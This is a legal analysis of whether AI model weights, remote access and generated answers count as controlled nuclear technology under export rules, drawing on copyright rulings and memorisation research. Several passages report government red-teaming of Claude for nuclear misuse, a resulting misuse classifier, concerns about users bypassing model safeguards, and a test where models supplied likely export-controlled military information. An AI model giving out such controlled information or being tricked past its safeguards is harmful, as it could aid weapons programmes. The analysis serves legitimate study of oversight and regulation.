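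The Regional Court of Munich ruled on 11 November in a case that GEMA, the German collecting society for music, had brought against two companies in the OpenAI group over lyrics by nine well-known German authors (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT repeated large parts of them word for word in answer to simple requests.

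According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in two of the models. An account on Mondaq reports that the probabilities of the tokens in the memorised lyrics were often close to 100%, the same kind of evidence that Cooper and colleagues used for books. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court found that memorising the lyrics in the model and delivering them to the user were both acts of reproduction.

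OpenAI relied on an exception that lets companies copy works to analyse text and data. The court accepted that the exception covered copies made while preparing the training data, but held that it did not cover lyrics that remained in the finished model, because keeping them there no longer served any analysis. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

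The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The London judge found that the weights did not store a copy, while the Munich judges found that particular lyrics could be recovered from particular models. Both findings could be correct, because the cases concerned different models and works, and the book study shows that memorisation varies widely. An English court that saw a model generate a whole novel from its first few words might find that the model's weights did store a copy. The courts disagree more sharply over whether "patterns" detailed enough to regenerate the original can amount to a copy.

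Neither ruling is settled. In December 2025 Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She called this a point with "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", as Tobitt reported. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

OpenAI's case is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. It was still pending in July 2026, when the lower court largely sided with GEMA in a case against the AI music company Suno, as the German music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026). That judgment was not final either.

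### A copy and a piece of information

Even a final ruling that weights contain copies would not determine their export classification. Copyright protects an author's expression, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls specific information about a listed item, whatever words or drawings convey it. A model can therefore infringe copyright without containing controlled information, or the reverse.

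| What a test recovers from a model | Could it be a copy? | Could it be technology? |
|---|---|---|
| A published novel, word for word | Yes | No, it concerns no listed item |
| A published reactor textbook, word for word | Yes | No, it is in the public domain |
| An unpublished maintenance manual for a listed pump, word for word | Yes | Yes |
| The same manual's clearances and steps, in different words | Less likely | Yes |
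| One unpublished tolerance for a listed pump | Very unlikely | Possibly, if it is specific and required |

Copyright still protects a song after its lyrics are published, but the group's controls don't cover technology that has been published without restriction. That alone would make GEMA's evidence useless in an export case, even if the lyrics had contained nuclear information.

If Getty wins its appeal, the copyright and export-control tests will differ more than they do now. Getty argues that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy. According to *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026), its case is that the weights infringe because making them in Britain would have infringed copyright. That argument concerns how Stability made the weights, whereas an export official has to ask what information they convey to the person who receives them.

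The Munich ruling still shows that a court can accept a file of weights as a way of storing particular text. The group's definition of technical data is also open to new forms of record, so a government could cite the ruling against an exporter who argues that weights are only numbers and cannot be a manual. But the government would have to prove that the exporter's model contained the manual.

### Nuclear tests of Claude

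Much less is public about what nuclear information models contain than about what they contain from novels. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which also administers the Part 810 export rules, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the American developer Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency's experts tested whether people could misuse the model for purposes such as developing weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading model in a top secret environment. Firstpost reported that the company had not disclosed any findings because of the nature of the work.

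In 2025 the two organisations published some results from a related project. After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency had drawn up the list at a classification level that let it share the indicators with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used them to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

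FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations, to protect its users' privacy. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

Every error was a missed weapons query, so these figures imply that nearly three quarters of the 300 prompts were weapons queries and only about 80 were harmless. Zero false alarms in 80 prompts is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. A rate that high would matter in ordinary use, where nearly every conversation is harmless.

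When Anthropic applied the classifier to a share of Claude's real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as false alarms. The classifier also caught concerning prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

The classifier is a tool for detecting misuse, and its categories do not match the export lists. It would presumably treat a conversation about maintaining a primary coolant pump as harmless, but an answer that included an unpublished procedure for a listed pump would contain technology. It might also flag a request about a complete nuclear explosive device, which is not a listed item. Its test figures measure how well it sorts conversations. They do not measure Claude's nuclear knowledge, let alone show whether Claude's weights record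 any particular document.

### What outsiders cannot check

Secrecy affects independent testing as well as the results of government tests. The extraction methods that work for *Harry Potter* require the tester to have the original text, both to write the prompt and to recognise the answer. Anyone can buy the novel, but only a pump maker and its customers have the pump maker's manual, and only people with a security clearance may see a classified report. Without the document, an independent researcher could not tell whether a detailed, plausible answer was accurate, invented or memorised.

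The owner of a document can run the test but may have good reasons not to publish the result. Announcing that a model reproduces a page would confirm that the page is genuine and direct other people to the model. If the page is classified, the announcement itself might reveal a secret.

The owner of a manual can test an open-weight model on its own computers. Testing a closed model is harder because the owner would have to send the opening of a controlled passage to the developer's server. If staff in another country could read the prompt, the owner might need an export licence to run the test. The developer could run the test instead, but then the owner would have to give the developer the manual.

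Many developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it for a particular document, as anyone can with OLMo 2's. For most leading models, they have to infer from the outputs whether a document was included, and they often cannot tell whether a technical answer was memorized or reasoned out. A correct figure might come from a leaked drawing, or the model might have calculated it from published engineering formulae.

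### Findings that would make weights a record

Suppose the pump company gives its model the first line of an unpublished maintenance procedure, and the model produces the next page with the right clearances in the right order. Suppose also that the prompt contains none of the answer and that the model does not reproduce comparable pages absent from its training data. A government could then reasonably call the weights a record of that procedure, just as a tape is a record even though it needs a machine to play it. The finding would apply only to that procedure and that model, not to the general-purpose model the company started from or to another developer's model trained on the same pages.

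Accurate answers in different words could also be evidence, but they are harder to interpret. If the model gave the right clearances for every pump in its training manuals, but did no better than guessing on similar pumps that the company designed later, its weights would very probably contain information from the manuals. If it did equally well on both, it would seem to be working out the clearances from general engineering knowledge, and its answers might then contain technology that was not stored in its weights.

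A trace that only the manual's owner can detect would be weaker support for the claim that a model contains the information. The information may be present statistically, but nobody who received the weights could learn a clearance from them. An exporter could argue that a record must be readable by some means, and every example in the group's definition, from blueprints to read-only memories, is readable.

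High marks in a nuclear engineering examination would not support calling a model's weights technical data, because examinations test general knowledge that is in public textbooks. A secret finding that a model gives useful help with a weapon would be serious, but it would not support that conclusion either. The help could come from reasoning about published facts, and it might concern something on neither list.

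It is harder to show that weights do not contain a document. Cooper and colleagues point out that a passage that fails their test may still be in the weights in a form that the chosen prompt did not bring out. A developer's best evidence is its training data, since a model cannot have memorised a document if the data included neither the document nor a close copy. A company that kept a searchable archive of its data could prove that a particular manual was absent, but one that trained on billions of web pages and kept no such archive may not know whether a leaked manual was among them.

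## Closed models under the definitions: weights, remote access and answers

A closed model's weights may remain in one country while people abroad receive its answers, so an official has to apply the Nuclear Suppliers Group's definitions separately to the weights, the remote use and each answer.

### Weights as software

The group defines a program as a sequence of instructions, and a file of weights contains none. The program that runs a model multiplies and adds numbers in a set order, which stays the same if the operator loads differently trained weights for the same design. On this view, weights are data that a program needs, not a program.

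A government could reply that a language model's weights do the job that a programmer's written instructions do in ordinary software. Training produces these numbers, and the program that runs the model cannot answer anything without them. A developer can also pack the weights and that program into one executable file, which a customer starts like any other program. The government could argue that it would be odd for the software rules to cover the weights in that file but not when they are sent separately. An exporter could answer that a company can also pack a price list into a program without turning the prices into instructions.

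The Dual-Use List's entry on robots, in the 2019 edition that the IAEA published, mentions sensors that can modify "programmed instructions" or numerical program data. The drafters evidently thought that numbers could belong to a program, which is some support for the government, but they also named the numbers separately from the instructions, which is some support for the exporter.

The dispute makes no practical difference for a general-purpose model. The Trigger List's software rule requires software to be especially designed for an item such as a reactor vessel or a coolant pump, which a general-purpose model is not. The Dual-Use List covers only software specified in an entry. The category that contains the radiation shielding window has three software entries: one for certain robots, presses, furnaces and other machines, one for machine tools, and one for the units that control machine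 tools. None of them mentions the window, so software for making or using shielding windows is not listed, even if a window maker wrote it solely for that purpose.

Unlike the other two entries, the entry for control units does not contain the words "specially designed". It covers software that lets electronic devices steer a machine tool along five or more coordinated axes, so coverage depends on what the software can do. A general-purpose model connected directly to such a machine might come close to meeting this definition. A chatbot that only drafts commands for the machine is more like "part programming" software. A note to the machine-tool entry leaves that software uncontrolled as long as it does not operate the machine itself.

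### Weights as technology

In a 2026 analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Kolja Brockmann notes that technical data may take many forms and "could thus conceivably include" AI algorithms, training data and models. But controls cover only information that is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance, characteristics or functions. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that most would fail this test, even if the finished model passed it. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose model would usually fail too. Brockmann adds that governments could not control every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

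For more specialised models, Brockmann suggests looking at how they were made. Raw data alone enable little, but developers select, label and structure data with a goal in mind, so the finished data set is evidence of what the model is for. Many arms producers build or commission their own data sets, which makes it easier to judge whether a model is required for a weapon or specially designed for it.

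This kind of evidence is more useful for classifying software than technology, because whether software is specially designed depends on its maker's purpose. Technology is information, and the clearance between two parts of a pump is the same information whether or not the developer meant the model to learn it.

Brockmann works mainly from the texts of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agrees export controls on conventional arms and general dual-use goods. National lists often combine its entries with the nuclear ones, although the two groups' wording differs in several places. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks each entry with a letter showing which group's wording it is based on.

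| | Wassenaar wording, as SIPRI describes it | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Specific information "necessary" to develop, produce or use a product | Specific information "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item |
| Limit on the control | Only information required for the controlled performance, characteristics or functions | Information "directly associated" with the item; no definition of "required" |
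| Examples of technical data | Include models and tables | Include models but not tables |
| Software that no entry names | Controlled if "specially designed or modified" for a listed item | Trigger List: controlled if "especially designed or prepared" for a listed item. Dual-Use List: not controlled |

An exporter might argue that the nuclear definition excludes weights because its examples omit "tables", and a file of weights resembles a table of numbers more than a blueprint or a manual. That argument would probably fail because the list of examples is open-ended. A government's argument that the word "models" covers AI models would probably fail too. The same word in the American definition of technology dates at least to 1996, as a footnote in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out, well before anyone could have meant a language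 model.

More importantly, the nuclear control is broader than the Wassenaar one. A manual that explains how to grease a listed pump is directly associated with the pump, so it may need a licence under the nuclear text. It would normally be free of control under the Wassenaar test, because greasing has nothing to do with what sets that pump apart from others. The European Union interprets its nuclear entries in the broader way. A model that retains routine maintenance instructions is therefore more likely to count as technology if the instructions concern a reactor.

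Technology can take the form of skills, but it must still be specific information required for a listed item, and a general ability to reason about glass, metals and pumps is not specific to any of them. A government that wanted to control a general-purpose model could also rely on the definition of technical assistance, which includes "skills" and "working knowledge", because anyone who obtains the weights of a very capable model acquires something like an engineer's skill and can apply it to a listed item as easily as to anything else. But if general ability were enough, a university would need an export licence to teach engineering to foreign students.

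American lawyers nevertheless regard weights as the part of a model that best fits export law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself", and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. Both essays concern the US Commerce Department's dual-use rules. They support the view that a file of weights can be technology, but a nuclear licensing officer would still have to name the listed item that the information is for.

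### A model trained on a plant's own documents

The controlled item is much easier to name when a company trains a model on unpublished documents about its own products. *AI and Intellectual Property*, an article from the British barristers' chambers 3PB, describes organisations that train bespoke AI systems on their technical drawings, research and design documents. According to the article, a model can be controlled technology only if it meets a listed specification or conveys information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

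The company that trained a model on its coolant pump manuals could meet this condition. If tests showed that the weights were a record of a maintenance procedure, the company would need a licence to give them to a foreign customer or store them where administrators in another country could open the file.

A power station's archive would be harder to classify because it mixes controlled and uncontrolled documents. In an explanatory note to the Trigger List, the Nuclear Suppliers Group describes a reactor as basically including what is inside or attached to the reactor vessel, the equipment that controls power in the core, and the components that contain, touch or control the primary coolant. Separate entries cover reactor equipment such as control rods, steam generators and certain neutron detectors. The list does not cover manuals for the electrical switchyard or the visitor centre, even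 if the station has never published them. A model trained on the whole archive might retain many confidential pages but no technology as the group defines it, though a single retained page about the control rods could be enough to require a licence.

For a Trigger List item, a government could also use the software rule, without having to prove that the model retained anything. It would treat the weights and the running program as one piece of software and argue that the company had "especially prepared" it for maintaining a listed pump. Under this rule, training the model only on published manuals would not help the company, because the public-domain exemption depends on whether the software itself is freely available, and the company has kept its model private.

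The company could argue that its model still translates letters and summarises contracts, so the extra training did not prepare it especially for the pump. That argument is weaker if the company sells the model as a pump maintenance assistant and sets it to refuse other requests. The government could not use this approach for a shielding window, because the Dual-Use List has no software entry for windows.

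Companies can avoid part of the problem by keeping the manuals in a searchable database instead of retraining the model on them. Each time an employee asks a question, a separate program copies the relevant pages into the prompt. The general-purpose model's weights don't change, and the controlled pages stay in ordinary files that the company can restrict to authorised staff. If an outside developer runs the model, however, those pages are sent to the developer's server with each prompt, so the company has to know where the server is and who can read the prompts.

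### Remote access and the June 2026 order

The Nuclear Suppliers Group does not define "transfer", so national law determines whether running a model from abroad is a transfer of its software or weights. The most direct test so far came from the United States and concerned cyberattacks rather than nuclear goods.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the American developer Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export of its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Officials worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and get help attacking computer systems. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department let a limited set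 of vetted users return to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

The letter treated network access to a model as a "release" of the model, contrary to the department's own practice. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives neither technology nor source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued over the letter, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

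The Harvard Law Review essay finds further support for this objection in the department's rules. In 2016 the department explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Under the rules, giving a foreign national in the United States object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, is also not an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

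A defender of the letter could point to distillation, in which somebody sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another. If users can copy a model's abilities this way, access to it may be worth nearly as much as a copy of its weights. The essay calls the argument weak because reverse engineering of object code carries a similar risk.

Distillation would do little to bring a general-purpose model under the nuclear lists either, since a copy of general abilities is no more specific to a listed item than the original. It is a more serious concern for the pump company, because a customer who asked its model thousands of questions could reconstruct most of a maintenance manual. But the customer would get that information from the answers, so a government could control each answer that contained a pump clearance without treating access itself as an export.

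The Commerce Department also relied on powers that the nuclear guidelines do not provide. One lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another covers items that might be diverted to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify which controlled items the two models were necessary for. A nuclear licensing officer would have to identify those items to treat a model as technology.

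US rules on remote access have since expanded, but the expansion would not classify a model's answers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips and servers (BIS, 2026). The rule controls the end use of advanced computing items in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

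In its *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025), the European industry association DIGITALEUROPE wants the European Union to count electronic access as an export only if somebody has "transmitted" software or technology outside the Union. Storing software on a foreign server would become an export only when somebody downloaded it in a form they could run. Under this proposal, a person who uses a closed model from abroad would receive no software, but any technology in the answer would still leave the Union.

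### Answers as technology

*AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in late 2025 on the national security law website Just Security, argues that governments have concentrated on chips and weights and neglected what models produce. US export rules define controlled information by its content and use, and do not require a human author. The article concludes that a detailed design for a missile guidance system would therefore be controlled whether a person photocopied it or an AI model generated it.

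The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the article, tested this with models from four leading US developers. An expert who used to classify items under the US arms export rules helped judge the answers. Plain questions, with no attempt to evade safeguards, led every model to produce information that would probably need a licence in at least one category of military goods. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, and it kept the categories secret. The test shows that models can give controlled answers in some military fields, but not how often they do or whether they would for nuclear items.

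The legal argument largely applies to the nuclear lists too. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's definition of technology refers to specific information and the item it is for, but does not mention who or what produced it. National controls on electronic transfers can then cover the delivery. Canada's export list, for example, has separate groups for nuclear and nuclear dual-use items, and the law firm Cassels notes that it applies to technology sent by intangible means. A model's answer sent abroad from a server in Toronto could therefore be a transfer in the same way as an emailed drawing.

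Answers can also be software. If a model writes a program specially designed to operate a machine listed in a software entry, the program may need a licence even though the model does not.

Developers can object that their models learn mainly from public text, so most answers only repeat public information. Just Security accepts that many answers will be exempt for this reason but argues that the exemption has limits. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no source contained. Giving an answer to one user also does not publish it, even if anyone can use the model.

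The nuclear exemption covers information that "has been made available", and a model's answer does not exist until somebody requests it. A developer might argue that its service makes the information available to anybody who asks, and that users may pass the answers on. That argument would be more persuasive for an answer that many users had already received and were free to share, but it would not cover the first time the answer was given.

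No employee of an AI developer reads a model's answer before it leaves the server, whereas an engineer who emails a drawing has chosen to send it. This does not exempt the answer under the group's guidelines, because governments agree to control the transfer of listed technology regardless of what the sender knows. National law determines how far ignorance protects a company from punishment. In the United States, civil liability for export violations is strict, so Just Security argues that a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

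The article identifies the company that develops and runs a closed model as the most likely exporter, because that company decides who may use the model and what safeguards it has. The foreign user is only the recipient. If the pump company rents computing power and offers its own trained model to power stations, it is more likely to be the exporter than the owner of the computers. The pump company supplied the manuals and chose the customers, and the owner might know nothing about either.

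Licensing would be hard to carry out even if it were clear who should apply. An expert may need hours to classify one technical answer, and the result can depend on the user's nationality and location, which users can misrepresent. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June 2026 so that it could collect information on citizenship. Even with a verified passport, the developer would still have to determine, in the seconds before the user received it, whether a newly generated paragraph was specific, required and unpublished.

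Just Security recommends that governments set stricter expectations for the most sensitive fields and account for what foreign models already provide. It also recommends that developers cover their own staff with the technology control plans that universities and defence companies use. These plans combine logs of who used a model, screening of personnel, limits on access and regular audits. The pump company could adopt such a plan for its maintenance model, because it knows who its employees are and which manuals it used. A developer with millions of anonymous users could not easily extend such a plan to them.

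The group's text lists forms that technical assistance may take, such as training and consulting, but does not require that a person provide it. A user who follows a model's repair instructions has received instruction in the ordinary sense of the word. An exporter could still argue that the examples suggest a human provider and that a program has no skills to pass on.

For most answers, it makes no difference who is right. A written answer that contains a controlled dimension is a record of that dimension, so it can be technical data whether or not it is also assistance. The distinction could matter in a long conversation where a model reviews a user's failed attempts and suggests corrections until a listed item works, without ever stating a complete procedure. An official who looked only for technical data might find nothing specific enough in any single reply, and treating the whole conversation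 as consulting would describe the help better. Some national rules on helping foreign weapons programmes apply to assistance given by a person, so a government applying them might have to treat the company that runs the model as the provider.

**Wrong answers.** Models sometimes invent plausible details. An invented tolerance is not information required to make a window, since a manufacturer who used it might fail to make one. Strictly, a false answer therefore isn't "technology" under the definition. The developer can hardly rely on this in advance, because it usually doesn't know which answers are false. An official who suspected a violation would also need someone able to check the answer, probably the manufacturer.

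### Four answers about a shielding window

Suppose a developer runs a closed general-purpose model in one country, and a user in another asks it about a 150-millimetre radiation shielding window. The window is listed under entry 1.A.1 of the Dual-Use List, and entry 1.E.1 covers the technology for it.

| What the model does | Deciding clause | Likely exporter | Need for a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
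| Repeats a published page | The public-domain exemption for technology | The developer, if the page were controlled | No |
| Combines public facts into a new production method | "Specific information required" in the definition of technology | The developer | Probably, if the method is detailed and works |
| Reveals an unpublished drawing from its training data | Entry 1.E.1, read with the definition of technical data | The developer, or the window company if it offers the model | Yes |
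| Helps a user who has stated a weapons purpose | Paragraph 5, the catch-all control | The developer | Depends on what the developer knows or officials have told it |

When a model repeats a textbook's method for calculating the thickness of shielding, it sends the answer to one person, but the publisher has already released the information. The exemption for public information is less certain to apply if the user also asks the model to choose a glass and a thickness for a new window, because that recommendation may not be public.

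The new production method is the hardest to classify. Every fact behind it is in print, but nobody has published the sequence of steps, so the public-domain exemption does not cover the method as a whole. The basic research exemption does not apply either, because the user wants to manufacture something.

The developer's best argument is that the new method is not "required", because manufacturers already make such windows in other ways. An official could answer that this reading would also exempt every existing method, since each manufacturer can do without its competitors' methods. The official would have a stronger case if the steps gave the glass its listed density or let the factory make it thick enough. Advice to control the temperature and inspect for bubbles would be too general under any reading.

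What the developer exported also depends on whether the user or the model put the information together. If the user pasted in a complete method and asked the model to correct the grammar, the developer sent back only what the user already had. If the user supplied half the steps and the model worked out the rest, the developer exported at most the steps the model added.

The unpublished drawing is a clearer case, since the window company itself would need a licence to send it abroad. The developer is the likely exporter even if it did not know the drawing was in its training data. If the window company trained the model itself and opened it to foreign customers, the window company is the likely exporter instead.

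The developer's main defence would be that the drawing had already leaked onto a public website, from which the developer collected it for training. The law is unsettled on whether a leak puts a document in the public domain. The company that owns the drawing is best placed to prove the match, but it might not learn of the answer unless the user or the developer reported it.

The user with a weapons purpose has written that the window is for a laboratory developing a nuclear explosive device. If the answer contains listed technology, the model's developer needs a licence under the ordinary rules. If the laboratory is also in a non-nuclear-weapon state, governments should refuse that licence under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. Paragraph 5 matters when the answer contains only unlisted help, such as a plan for installing a window that is too thin to be covered by the entry.

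Paragraph 5 may not cover an answer that only repeats a published page. A government could argue that the public-domain exemption does not limit this catch-all control, because the exemption is in the annex that contains the Dual-Use List and paragraph 5 concerns items outside that annex. The developer could reply that a public fact is not an "item", and that the group would be unlikely to exempt a page about listed goods but control one about unlisted goods. The text supports either reading, so the answer would depend on national law.

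The developer's duty also depends on whether it knows what the user wrote. The message is on its server, but perhaps no employee has read it. The European rule requires exporters to report a weapons purpose they are "aware" of, so the developer could deny knowledge until an employee read the message. That denial would be less convincing if a monitoring program had flagged the conversation and staff had ignored the alert.

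Officials can remove the doubt by informing the developer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department has often done this with chip exporters, sending private letters that require licences for dealings with particular Chinese customers. A letter naming the laboratory would work the same way if the developer could recognise the laboratory's staff among its users. If the user had claimed to work for a hospital, and neither the developer nor any official had reason to doubt it, the catch-all control would not apply to unlisted help, but the unpublished production drawing would still need a licence.

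## Open-weight models and the public-domain exemption

Publishing a model's weights usually exempts them from export control under the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, even though the developer can no longer choose who receives them. The group does not control technology or software that "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A government could therefore establish that weights are technology or software and still be unable to control them if anyone may download and pass them on. OpenMC, a free radiation-transport program, is exempt from US controls in much the same way.

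Most general-purpose models do not need the exemption, because an official could not name a listed item that their weights are specifically for. The exemption matters when the weights would otherwise need a licence, for example if the pump company published the assistant it trained on its own unpublished manuals, or if a developer released a general-purpose model that had memorised an unpublished drawing of a shielding window.

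The EU control list of November 2025, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), exempts public technology in every category but public software only in Categories 1 to 9. For Category 0, which covers nuclear materials, facilities and equipment, the software note exempts only the minimum code needed to install, run and repair items that officials have already licensed. Under that wording, if an official classified the pump assistant as nuclear software, publishing it would not release it from control. The company would do better to argue that its weights are technology, since the nuclear technology note exempts public information.

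### The moment of release

Governments disagree on whether the pump company would need a licence to upload its assistant to a public website if the maintenance procedures in the assistant's weights were previously unpublished.

According to *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's non-binding guidance for researchers, the exemption covers only material that is already public. A forthcoming paper or piece of open-source software qualifies only if the controlled material in it is public before the release. Otherwise, the Commission warns, releasing that material without a licence could be a violation. German officials also treat publication as an export if people abroad can order or view the material, even when the publisher is German.

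British rules are similar for unpublished material. According to the UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research*, a scientist needs a licence to send controlled research abroad for peer review, but not once the research is published. The University of Cambridge gives its staff the same warning about foreign reviewers in *Publications and export controls*. AI developers often give weights to outside testers or hosting companies before a launch. If the weights contained controlled technology, each of these transfers abroad would need a licence, even in a country that did not require one for the launch itself.

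The US Department of Commerce is more permissive. Sivakumar's *Publication is not a Panacea* explains that the department's rules generally exclude open-source software that is published and publicly available. Under an older set of questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a paper fell outside the export rules even if the researcher's Energy Department grant required clearance before publication, although publishing it in breach of the grant might bring penalties under other laws. Part 810, the Energy Department's rule on nuclear technology, likewise exempts technology prepared for publication.

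By contrast, the State Department maintains that under US arms rules, anyone who wants to release controlled technical data must first obtain authorisation. Export Law Blog objects that the department described the public domain very differently in 1996, when an encryption developer named Bernstein sued it over restrictions on discussing his software. The US approach therefore depends on which agency is in charge.

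The Commission's reading fits the nuclear guidelines better, because at nine o'clock the pump procedures were available only to the company and its customers. A licence requirement can deter the first upload and gives officials a chance to object before the file spreads, so it offers some protection even if it ends at the moment of the breach.

Applying for that licence would be awkward. The Commission gives the example of a researcher whose article contains controlled technology for signal analysers, a kind of electronic test equipment. A general EU licence covers sending that technology to the United States, but it doesn't cover submitting the article to a US journal, because people all over the world will read it. The Commission advises the researcher to ask the authorities about omitting the controlled passages or restricting access to them, and to apply for an individual licence if neither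 is feasible.

A developer cannot delete a passage from a file of weights in the same way. It might have to retrain the model without the manuals. If it restricts access instead, the model may no longer qualify as public.

### Open-weight licences and download forms

A file on a public website may still come with conditions, and limits on redistribution matter more for the exemption than limits on use. The licences for three models from 2025 show how much these conditions vary.

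| Model | Limits on use | Conditions for passing on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (China), MIT licence | None | Keep the copyright and licence notice |
| Mistral Large 3 (France), Apache 2.0 licence | None | Include the licence, keep notices and mark changed files |
| Llama 4 (United States), Meta's own licence | Forbids several uses, including in nuclear industries | Include Meta's licence and display its attribution; no rights for people or companies based in the European Union |

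DeepSeek's and Mistral's terms clearly satisfy the test because they do not limit who may receive the weights. They do require people who share the weights to include some text.

Meta's ban on nuclear uses would stop the pump company from building its assistant on Llama 4, but it would not stop a software archive from handing out copies, so by itself it probably doesn't defeat the exemption. The rule about Europe is a bigger problem for the exemption, because Europeans may use products that contain Llama 4 but Meta gives them no permission to copy or distribute the weights. The Chinese company Tencent went further in its licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator released in December 2024, which excludes the European Union, Britain and South Korea and forbids people elsewhere from distributing the model in those places.

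Both companies could answer that they have only withheld a copyright licence, and copyright restrictions do not count. The UK government's *The Export Control Order 2008* (2008) disregards only restrictions that arise "solely" from copyright. An open-weight licence is usually also a contract that the user accepts, so an official could argue that the restriction also arises from contract. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training program, not a person, sets the numbers. If it does not, Tencent's ban on distribution rests on contract alone, and the copyright proviso would not cover it.

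Requiring a form to download weights can also affect the exemption. Hugging Face, a website where many developers publish weights, lets a developer admit everyone who fills in a form or approve each request by hand. The European Commission still considers information public if it requires registration or a fee, as long as everybody may register or pay, but not if the owner decides on each request individually. On this view, weights remain exempt if the form admits everyone, but not if the developer approves each request.

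British guidance is stricter. *Exporting military or dual-use technology* excludes technology from the public domain if people need a password to access it or must get it from a supplier who controls the supply. The University of Cambridge's *Exemptions* tells researchers that information requiring registration is not in the public domain. A developer that used an automatic registration form could therefore meet the Commission's test but not Cambridge's, though the university's advice does not bind a court.

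Price has also affected whether material is exempt. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) discusses technical handbooks that cost about $500 to publish and sold for about $15,000. Under the US rules of the time, these were not exempt because the price exceeded the cost of reproduction and distribution. Model weights released for free would have passed this test. In its comment to a US government inquiry, the Abundance Institute (2024) predicted dozens or even hundreds of degrees of openness between fully closed and fully open models, and doubted that anyone could draw a principled line among them. The nuclear exemption requires such a line, and officials already draw it in different places.

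The differences can become irrelevant if a model's licence allows redistribution. One person who has filled in the developer's form may then post the weights on a site with no form, where anyone can obtain the same file without asking. After that, it is hard to see what restriction remains.

### Unpublished training data and leaks

Publishing a model makes its weights public, but not necessarily the documents it was trained on. Whether those become public too depends on what people can extract from the weights.

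If the pump assistant gives a complete maintenance procedure to anyone who asks an ordinary question, the company has made that procedure available about as effectively as if it had posted the page. The company could then email the same page to a foreign customer without a licence. Any page the assistant does not reproduce would stay controlled, just as handwritten notes on a published drawing do.

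The case is weaker if the model produces the procedure only after a user enters the first fifty tokens of the manual. Only people who already have the manual can do that, so the information has hardly become available to the public. If only a statistical test can detect the page, an official would struggle to show either that the page had become public or that the weights had conveyed it.

Evidence that a page is easy to extract therefore strengthens both the company's argument that the page is now public and the government's argument that the original upload exported technology. In a country that follows the Commission's reading, the company might be free to share the page today and still face a penalty for having published the model.

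Someone other than the owner may also publish the weights. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within days somebody posted them online. Because Meta had decided who could have them, the weights would not have been public under the Commission's test before the leak. Afterwards, people with no agreement with Meta could download them freely. Nothing suggests that the model contained controlled nuclear technology, but a leak of the pump assistant would raise the question of whether leaked weights are in the public domain.

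According to European Commission guidance, a researcher who uses sensitive information that is already public does not produce controlled technology just by using it. Whoever released the information without a licence broke the rules, but officials cannot blame the researcher for the release. A French developer could cite this guidance if it trained a model on a leaked drawing it found on an open website.

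A British developer would have more difficulty using the exemption. *Exporting military or dual-use technology* says technology is not in the public domain if putting it there breached a statutory prohibition, and gives classified material as an example. Imperial College London advises its staff that the exemption covers what is "lawfully" placed in the public domain. This resembles Judge Warren's view in the *Progressive* case that a clerk's mistake had not released two secret reports.

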